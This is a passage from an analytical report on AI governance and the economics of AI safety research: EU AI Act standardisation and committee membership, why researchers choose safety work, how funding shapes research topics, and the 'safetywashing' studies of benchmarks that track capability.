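The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on the quality management standard, EN 18286, by more than a year. The Commission originally wanted all the standards by April 2025, but later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the Act's high-risk duties were due to begin. EN 18286 was ready three weeks before then. The start-up advocates Kilian, Jäck and Ebel argued in *Making digital regulation work* (2025) that companies need at least 12 months to put such standards into practice. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has an interest in how the rules develop, but three weeks would have been too short by almost any estimate.

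In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also cites national governments' delays in setting up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems. The late standards therefore contributed to the postponement, though it might have happened even if they had been on time.

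Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the European work because they preferred to set standards internationally. The secretariat said the subject was technically complex, agreement took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Both accounts could be partly true. The companies clearly pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, but they would have done the same if they sincerely thought it was good enough. The delay hurt small companies, which couldn't tell what they would have to do.

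The new dates give companies a reason to finish the standards quickly, since further delays could leave them with legal duties and no standard to follow. This incentive works only if companies don't expect another postponement. The standards on cybersecurity (CEN's *prEN 18282*, 2026) and logging (CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) were still drafts in July 2026, and would have to be ready by early December to give companies a full year before the duties begin.

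### Who sits on the European committee?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's names and employers. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources, and found 143 people who said, or whose colleagues said, that they were involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%), and 13 from civil society (9%).

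More than half of the company representatives were European, usually one per company. Nearly a quarter worked for US companies, a few of which sent several people. The representatives included four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM.

The European Commission gave a different account in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a private platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or what "independent" meant.

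The two counts may not conflict as much as they seem to. Consultants may have described themselves as independent, and moving the 24 in Corporate Europe Observatory's count out of the industry group would reduce industry's share from 55% to 38%. Consultants may be independent or may speak for technology companies that pay them, and they don't have to declare their clients publicly. The LinkedIn count also covers less than half of the committee, if ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) is right that JTC 21 has more than 300 experts. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act also have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership.

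Some national committees publish their members, which provides firmer evidence. Industry had more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These committees decide how each country votes, so in that respect they matter more than the working groups.

Counting seats can still understate a company's influence, because a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who seemed to have reached a consensus because they voiced very similar opinions, but who turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but they could help shape it beforehand.

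The Commission's defence is that companies have the technical expertise that standards need and are the standards' main users. This is convincing for questions such as how to keep a reliable log of what an AI system did, but less so for how much bias is acceptable in hiring software. Knowing how to measure bias doesn't qualify an engineer to decide how much of it applicants should have to put up with.

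Start-ups complain about the committees too. Kilian and colleagues also found that participation and influence were unbalanced, though their main concern was that standards could become an expensive barrier for small companies. People who want cheaper rules can therefore object to the same few multinationals as people who want stricter ones.

### Paying for other voices

The EU already pays four organisations to represent people who might otherwise be missing from standards work. Its yearly grants average €1.65 million for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. The total, about €4.2 million a year, has to cover standards on every subject, from toys to medical devices.

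The money has some effect. The small-business organisation leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The environmental organisation mostly just follows the AI work, so a grant doesn't guarantee active participation.

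None of the four can vote. They have a right to give an opinion, but ETUC (2026) told standards officials that this right had "limited teeth". It added that influencing the vote means working through the national bodies, and that it doesn't have 34 experts, one for each country. If a half-time expert cost €50,000 a year, 34 would cost €1.7 million, which is more than four times ETUC's average grant but only about a thousandth of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A foundation could easily pay for them, but it would then be choosing whose opinions to support, and the experts should have to disclose who was funding them.

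European grants are also less useful when a standard originates in an international body. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. The four organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC committees, and taking part would roughly double their work.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including publishing experts' affiliations and making consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies and deprive the standards committee of their knowledge. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since experts can name their employers and keep their seats. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged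 the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

The Commission may be the strongest check on the companies. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. For earlier laws it had used consultants from Ernst & Young, but it decided to review the AI standards with its own staff. Ernst & Young works for industry and has people on the AI committee. If a standard isn't good enough, the Commission can refuse to cite it and write its own specifications. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001 without needing a majority on the committee. But it can only judge whether a standard fits the Act, so it has less basis for judging where the Act is vague.

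In the United States, NIST is trying to change who writes the first draft of a standard. Under its "zero drafts" pilot, NIST writes a preliminary text, asks the public for comments, and later submits a revised version to a standards body. By March 2026 it had released two outlines, one on testing AI systems and the other on documenting data and models, but not the full drafts. A university researcher who can't attend years of committee meetings could comment on a public draft in an afternoon. Companies would also lose some of the advantage they get from proposing their own policies when no draft exists.

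But NIST has its own interests. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that good standards would help AI spread through many industries. NIST presents the pilot as part of a plan to promote American approaches abroad. So a NIST draft might be more open than one from Microsoft and still favour American companies. Once NIST submits the draft, a standards committee can rewrite any of it, and the researcher who spent an afternoon commenting would have to join the committee to defend her suggestion.

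## Why do individuals choose this work?

A researcher who turns down $550,000 a year at an AI company to do safety research at a nonprofit for $250,000 is in effect giving the field $300,000 a year. Fear of dying in a catastrophe can't explain the sacrifice. If her work lowers everyone's chance of dying in one by one in a million, and she values her own life at $10 million, the reduction in her own risk is worth $10 to her. Someone who cared only about her own survival would take the higher salary and free ride on other people's research. But across 8 billion people, the same reduction would save 8,000 lives on average, so a researcher who cares about strangers could find the lower salary well worth it.

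She might also enjoy the problems, want to work with her friends, or expect the job to lead to a better one.

| Motive | Behaviour that would reveal it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Switching to duller work because it would reduce the danger more | Better prospects in the duller field |
| Moral conviction | Giving up money when nobody will find out | Dislike of the better-paid job |
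| Scientific interest | Leaving safety for a more interesting problem at the same pay | Loss of faith in safety research |
| Pay | Taking the highest offer, whatever the work | A plan to give the money away |
| Status | Refusing useful work that will never carry her name | A belief that published work helps more people |
| Friendship | Following colleagues to a new employer | A shared opinion of which employer is best |
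| Career prospects | Accepting low pay early, then leaving for a higher salary | New family expenses |

People often have several reasons to take the same job. A researcher at a famous laboratory may have a high salary, good friends and a chance to prevent a disaster, so it is hard to tell which of these matters most to her. Her priorities are clearer when she has to give up one to get another.

### What researchers report

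Surveys of safety researchers have mostly covered their beliefs and methods, not their reasons for joining the field. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, but asked about research with human subjects and the obstacles to it. They recruited mainly through a conference, and 71% of respondents worked in universities, so the sample has few people from AI companies, where pay is most likely to compete with other motives. Respondents were also unpaid, which may have favoured people who care about the field.

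Other surveys asked about people's fears of AI. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who aren't worried are unlikely to go to such a summit. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers of all kinds, in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. The team's summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published by Responsible AI UK, reports that the researchers' answers were very different from the warnings of extinction in the headlines. The questions also differed, since the first survey asked for the probability of a disaster and the second let people name any worry. Fear may well draw some people into safety research, but people may also become more afraid after they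 join.

Alignment researchers surveyed for AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) did not think their field was on track to solve its main problem. People who stay in a field they expect to fail are probably not motivated by the pleasure of success, though they may still enjoy the problems. One reader of the results expected the respondents to be fairly junior.

People may also understate their interest in money. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a collection of older surveys, includes one in which only 2 of 61 people said they would seek funding. Many more planned to read or work towards a degree, but students may need funding too.

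### How to put a price on a motive

Economists can measure what people will give up for a kind of work. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. Only some of the employers let scientists publish and pursue their own research. If scientists enjoy that freedom, employers who offer it can pay less. But scientists who publish also keep up with discoveries elsewhere, which can make them more productive, and employers may share that gain with them through higher pay.

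Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides, gives Stern's model of the salary, which in simpler notation is:

*w* = *γb* + *γ*(*φp* − *t*)*S*

Here *γ* is the scientist's ability, and *S* is 1 if the employer offers scientific freedom and 0 if it doesn't. A scientist with *γ* = 1 produces *b* without the freedom and *p* more with it. She receives a share *φ* of that extra and values the freedom itself at *t*. If *b* is $100,000, *p* is $20,000, *φ* is one half and *t* is $25,000, she earns $100,000 without the freedom and $85,000 with it. Her pay falls by $15,000, less than the $25,000 the freedom is worth to her, because she receives $10,000 of the extra $20,000 she produces.

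Comparing different people's salaries can hide this, because the best scientists tend to get the best offers of every kind. Suppose Carla gets three offers of $90,000 with freedom and one of $100,000 without it. David, who is less able, gets one offer of $60,000 with freedom and three of $70,000 without it. The offers with freedom average $82,500 and the others average $77,500, so freedom seems to come with higher pay, even though Carla and David would each have to give up $10,000 to get it.

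Stern therefore compared offers to the same person, using 164 offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job. Across people, the more scientific jobs seemed to pay more. Among offers to the same person, they paid less, even when Stern left out university jobs. Scientists of a given ability seem to accept lower pay for the freedom to do science, although the sample was small and the jobs may have differed in ways the survey missed.

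But a scientist may accept a pay cut as an investment in her career. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in company jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to consider it a burden. Sauermann and Roach point out that scientists who accept less now to build a reputation may demand more later or leave. Those who simply want to advance science have less reason to do either.

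Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI safety. It would need every offer each person received, including the ones they rejected, from companies, nonprofits, universities and governments. It would also need people who chose ordinary AI jobs, or it would count only those who had already decided in favour of safety. Researchers would have to value shares as of the day of the offer and record differences in computing power, colleagues, location and freedom to publish. To separate the motives, they could ask people for the lowest salary they would accept, changing one feature of the job at a time. For example, someone who wants status would demand much more to do research on shutting models down if her name could never appear on it. A second survey five years later would show who had treated the low salary as an investment.

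### What people have given up

Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough estimates of AI researchers' annual pay: about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers, around $1 million for many researchers at the leading companies, and more than $30 million for a few superstars. These figures cover AI research in general, and there is less information about safety jobs. In 2025, someone on LessWrong put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. The same person used a tax filing to estimate a ceiling on salaries at Open Philanthropy, then withdrew the estimate because many of its staff worked for a related company that files no such form.

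Government testers could also earn more in industry, as Michael Kratsios told Congress. But a pay gap between two employers overstates the sacrifice of anyone who could not have got the better-paid job. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) want scientific institutions to rely on collaboration and a shared mission instead of enormous salaries. Stern's result gives them some support, since an employer with an attractive mission may not have to match the highest offer, though it may still struggle to compete with one ten times as large as its own.

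In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down. They may have refused out of conviction, but also because they expected Anthropic's shares to rise. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it was worth about 24 times as much when it went public in November 2026. Even after allowing for newly issued shares, staying may have paid better than many of Meta's offers.

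Resignations can be more informative, because some people have left before collecting their shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let former employees keep theirs. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists several others who left with warnings, including Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. Sharma left in February 2026 to write and study poetry, which is hard to explain as an attempt to advance his career.

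Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Someone who cared mostly about money would have waited, although Coxon did keep shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His announcement drew more than 115 million views, but he could hardly have counted on that attention, whereas he was certain to lose the Anthropic shares.

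Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what competition would make it do later. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), some important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have similar fears, yet Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Where people choose to work therefore depends on where they think they can reduce the danger, as well as on how great they think it is.

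### How money creates supply

Suppose a software engineer who earns $200,000 a year needs six months of unpaid study to get a job in safety research. Switching would cost her $100,000 in pay, so she will probably stay where she is unless she has savings and strong convictions. A $60,000 grant would reduce the cost to $40,000. More people could then afford to switch, including some with weaker convictions. The strength of their convictions matters most in jobs where nobody can easily check the work.

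BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses, has become a large source of such grants. Manifund reports that BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, all but 27 of them that year. The 2026 grants averaged about $7,300. BlueDot's career transition grants generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, so well under half of the year's grants can have been for career transitions. Most of the grants probably paid for small projects, events or travel. Applicants for career grants wait 12 days on average, and in September Coefficient Giving handed its own career programme to BlueDot. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new safety organisations, offers up to $500,000 for a career change and says it has supported 200 career changes.

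Such counts overstate the effect if some recipients would have switched anyway. A better test would be to compare people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group were working on safety two years later.

New researchers also need someone to pay them after the grant runs out. In one $1 million funding round in 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applicants, and 33 received money. This seems to conflict with Coefficient's view that there are more promising projects than people, but both could be true if the field has plenty of beginners and few people who can lead a project.

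Funding can also create friendships. BlueDot is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. If someone moves there for a course, most of her friends may soon be people who work on AI safety. That would give her another reason to stay in the field and make it harder to tell them if she thinks their research is useless.

Coefficient Giving also wants experienced people to leave the AI companies. It thinks many of their employees could do more good by starting their own projects, and it offers to fund them through Project Tailwind. Coefficient has too few founders to spend the money it has, so this advice suits its own needs, but the advice may still be right.

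Matching employees' donations may give the most altruistic of them the strongest reason to stay. An Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong in 2025 that the company had matched early employees' donations of shares three to one, on up to half of their shares. Suppose an early employee has $1 million of shares that she will receive only if she stays. If she planned to keep them all, leaving would cost her $1 million. If she planned to donate half, leaving would cost her $500,000 and charities $2 million, of which $1.5 million would have come from Anthropic.

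### Inside or outside the companies?

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the danger that AI might seize power. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains why he joined a company whose technology he thinks has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He wanted to help design Claude's character and to see how the ideas he had written about worked in practice. He also thinks AI companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Even if he is wrong, he thinks some people can do good inside a harmful company.

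Critics doubt that people who work at AI companies can keep their judgement. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that every leading AI company is trying to build AI that improves itself, and that financial incentives push staff to play down where this might lead. It concludes that none of these companies would both notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop, and that anyone who joins one probably wouldn't either. When an interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky at what level of capability he would stop if he ran an AI company, he did not name one. He said he would stop if a model that could do unlimited harm showed concrete signs of wanting to, but in less clear cases he would first ask what a pause could achieve. That answer is reasonable, but someone who wants to continue could easily use it to justify doing so.

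Carlsmith accepts much of the criticism. He worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's researchers, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise it. He negotiated the right to publish without the company's approval, except about his work there. He says that being unable to write as much as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. But he decided to accept shares for now, partly to donate some of the money and partly for his own security and his family.

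Readers objected to the shares in particular, because Carlsmith might one day have to judge whether a model was safe. Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of his own shares hardly affected his decisions, and that he didn't notice any effect when he argued for things that would cost the company money. A reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Others thought that working among people who all believe in the company might distort judgement more than shares do, in which case giving up the shares would solve only part of the problem.

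*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says such jobs can do a lot of good or substantial harm, and that people should probably avoid some of them. That seems right, because the arguments are stronger for some jobs than for others. A researcher who studies how models behave gains a great deal from seeing unreleased ones, and outsiders can check much of what she publishes. Someone who helps decide whether to release a model also gains influence, but her shares may lose value if she says no, and the public can't see how she decided.

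Carlsmith considers having companies pay people in such jobs entirely in cash, and notes that their total pay would have to stay comparable with everyone else's. Otherwise people would earn less for working on safety, and good researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to make models more capable instead.

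## Does the source of the money change what gets studied?

An AI safety researcher has to pick a problem that someone will pay for. Suppose she wants to know whether chatbots make lonely teenagers lonelier. Funders may be inviting proposals only on other topics. She may guess that they prefer research on deceptive models and propose that instead, without anyone having turned her down. Or a company may pay for her study, dislike the results and keep them private. The public learns less about lonely teenagers in each case, but the evidence of the funders' influence would be different.

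| How money could change research | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Funders choose the topics | A topic grows after it gets money for reasons unrelated to its promise |
| Researchers anticipate what funders want | The same people choose or describe projects differently for different funders |
| Unwelcome results go unpublished | A list of studies begun, in which the unpublished ones are mostly unfavourable |

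A close match between grants and papers would not be enough, because funders also look for topics that researchers already find promising.

### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. Such research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', but the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Research on bias came mostly from universities.

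The team also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. The share of papers on each topic shows where companies and universities differ.

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
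| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about false statements twice as often as universities did, which fits commercial motives, since customers notice these errors. They wrote about misinformation, which mostly harms other people, about a third as often. But universities neglected persuasion and addiction just as much, so company money can't be the whole explanation. The counts are small and depend on the search terms. For example, a paper that mentioned "doctors" but not "hospitals" may not have been counted as medical.

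University researchers may avoid these topics because they lack data. To study how a chatbot affects its users, they would need records of real conversations, which the companies hold. If companies opened those records to outsiders and few people used them, funding or researchers' own interests would be a better explanation.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first. Their counts can't separate the two, because a company that fears lawsuits and a researcher who fears extinction might both prefer studying models in the laboratory to studying teenagers using them at home. Companies' choices have more influence because other researchers cite their papers an average of 78 times, compared with 22 for universities' papers.

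### Grants beside papers

The July 2026 dataset of AI safety events, the source of some of the funding totals above, includes both grants and counts of preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). The oddest result is for interpretability, where preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, yet the dataset contains only about $1 million of grants for it. That is about 37 times as many papers as you would expect from the field's average number of papers per dollar.

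Missing company spending could easily explain this. About $38 million more (37 times the $1.04 million) would bring interpretability back to the average. If a company researcher costs $1 million a year, that would pay for 38 researchers for one year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published a lot of interpretability research, but the dataset's grants don't include their salaries and computing power, or the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire. Some of the dataset's $84 million in grants with no specific safety topic may also have paid for interpretability.

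Grants are an even worse guide to how much research is done on training models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Preprints on the topic rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but the dataset has no itemised grants for it. The method began as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful, so companies had their own reasons to pay for the work.

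Governance has the opposite imbalance, with a larger share of the money than of the preprints. A governance grant may pay for a congressional fellow or advice to a ministry, neither of which produces a preprint, so the imbalance doesn't mean the money was wasted.

The dataset lists no itemised funding for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million by the end of 2025. About two-thirds of this came from Canada, Australia and the European Union. Some of those entries are budgets for whole institutes, so the total overstates how much went to testing. Still, governments and others had clearly become interested in evaluations.

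### What experts wanted funded

As that money was arriving, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which of 105 technical areas most deserved more funding. Respondents rated how much solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring real progress. An area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings, each out of 5. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

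Experts and funders therefore wanted similar things at about the same time. Experts may have persuaded funders, funders may have drawn experts into the area, or both may have reacted to the same new models. We can't tell which from the survey.

The ranking is also imprecise. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated areas in which they had expertise, so many were in effect judging the importance of their own work. The top area, predicting which abilities appear as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to 18.4 and it would have fallen out of the top five. The score for monitoring AI agents, 19.7 with nine raters, is more reliable.

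Eight areas were important but too big for $10 million, including protecting models from theft and understanding how they reason. Small donors might neglect such areas even if they cared about them most. $10 million is only about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so one very large funder may support research that a hundred small ones would not.

The survey was also poorly suited to finding support for research on lonely teenagers, because it covered only technical work and defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in losses.

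### When people cost more than computers

Research with human participants is expensive. One researcher told Bo and colleagues about a fully planned study of how people interact with AI that would have cost $300,000. The study did not go ahead because the researcher lost a major grant. Another researcher estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A funder that judges success by counting papers has an incentive to choose computational work, because $300,000 would pay for at least 300 such papers.

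But $300,000 is less than the average grant in the UK's Alignment Project, so the largest funders could afford many such studies. Money is also only part of the problem. Survey respondents rated lack of time as a bigger obstacle (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4) than lack of funding (2.3), although more money could buy some of that time. Technical researchers also saw less advantage in human studies than social researchers did.

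Some of the pressure comes from supervisors. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted better benchmark scores, planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research while fitting in the questions they cared about. Researchers might also anticipate donors' wishes in this way. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in human studies than most of their colleagues. We would need funders' lists of rejected proposals to learn whether they turn down human studies more often.

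### Safety and ethics

Researchers who study bias and other present harms often call their field AI ethics, and many think talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 conferences. The papers were split almost evenly between the two fields, and only 9.5% used terms from both. In the co-authorship network, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

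The divide is real but less complete than this suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had a record that mixed the two fields. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the fields depend on a few well-connected people, because the top 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 86% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that dependence seems to come from how academic networks work in general.

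They suggest that separate funding helps keep the groups apart, but they didn't measure funding. People who disagree about which harms matter most might write separately even if they shared a donor. A better test would be whether joint papers become more common after a funder starts paying for joint projects, and whether they continue once the money stops.

### How much does it cost to change a scientist's mind?

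Medical research has better evidence on whether money can move scientists to new topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites applications on a particular subject. According to a summary by ACSH, a pro-science advocacy group, the economist Kyle Myers used NIH data from 2002 to 2009 to estimate how much more money it took to attract scientists whose past work was less similar to that subject. He measured similarity by comparing the wording of their earlier abstracts with the aims of each invitation.

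In the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimates that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, which he calls a small difference, required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he adds that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

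It may take less money to get AI safety researchers to change topics, since many are young and few would have to replace laboratory equipment. But the result suggests that donors change a field more by choosing which newcomers can afford to enter and stay than by getting established researchers to switch. Grants as small as most of BlueDot's can matter a great deal to someone who hasn't yet chosen a topic.

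There is a cheaper way to attract a funder's money, which is to keep doing the same research and describe it differently.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, made this easy.

They first gave each model a capability score. They took its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. For the 26 chat models they used, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

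*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the safety ranking of five models swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, four models are one place out, so *ρ* = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones give −100%. Ren and colleagues considered anything below 40% low. Correlations for ordinary capability tests averaged 67.5%.

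| What the benchmark tests (higher scores are safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting tricks written by people to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

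They concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A company could improve its results on these just by training a bigger model. On some others, a bigger model tends to do worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the similar example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon.

The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as the topic being studied. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and gets 90% right, while another is 60% sure and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, gives them 0.09 and 0.24 because it also rewards accuracy. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while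 a measure of calibration error alone had a 20% correlation.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may be safer. But the correlation affects what a grant achieves. Suppose a donor pays $1 million for a method that raises a model's truthfulness score from 60 to 70. If next year's larger model would score 75 without the method, the donor has paid to get the improvement one year earlier, since the company would have made it anyway for commercial reasons.

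Ren and colleagues name three causes of safetywashing: people assume that anything from a safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers word grant applications to please funders. The correlations show that researchers could mislead funders in this way, but they don't show whether any do. To find out, someone would have to compare what researchers told a safety funder with how they described the same project elsewhere. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which also relies on grants, so they probably knew the temptation first-hand.

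Later work supports part of the argument. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and again found that several safety tests track capability. One is the accuracy score on a bias test called BBQ. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model.

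Desai and colleagues found that tests labelled as measuring bias often ranked models quite differently from one another, as did tests labelled as measuring refusal of harmful requests. The tests may be bad, or a label like "bias" may cover several different things. Either way, a company can choose which test's results to report.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same freedom within a single test, which asks a model to judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The test's headline measure had a 76% correlation with a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a 16% correlation. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline measure. Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent conflict between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation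 of −64% across seven models, vanished when they tested 18, which is a reason to be careful with all such correlations.

### Results that nobody sees

The best-known evidence that sponsors affect results comes from medicine. In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 48 studies of how sponsorship relates to results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the plan for a later review of surgery, reports that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to reach a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). It was also less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

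Selective publication can produce such a gap without anyone falsifying results. If 50 out of 100 trials favour the drug, and sponsors publish all of those but only half of the unfavourable ones, readers see 50 favourable trials and 25 unfavourable ones. The favourable share is then 67% instead of 50%. That is 1.33 times as high, almost exactly the ratio Cochrane found.

The association could also arise because drug companies pay for trials mainly when they already expect the drug to work, or because they compare it with a weak alternative. The Cochrane reviewers found that the industry's studies were about as well conducted as others by the usual measures, but that their conclusions sometimes went further than their data. Only five of 11 studies of surgical research found the association.

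More recent trials have the same ambiguity. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Independent funders may have made the trials stricter, or they may have joined trials whose outcome was less certain.

Many countries require companies to register drug trials in advance, so researchers can look for trials that were never published. AI companies don't have to register their safety experiments. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and thought it might be holding research back for competitive reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding research to protect a useful method or to hide an embarrassing result. Studies are also getting harder to repeat. Chesterman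 and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities struggle to reproduce or challenge research on systems that companies own.

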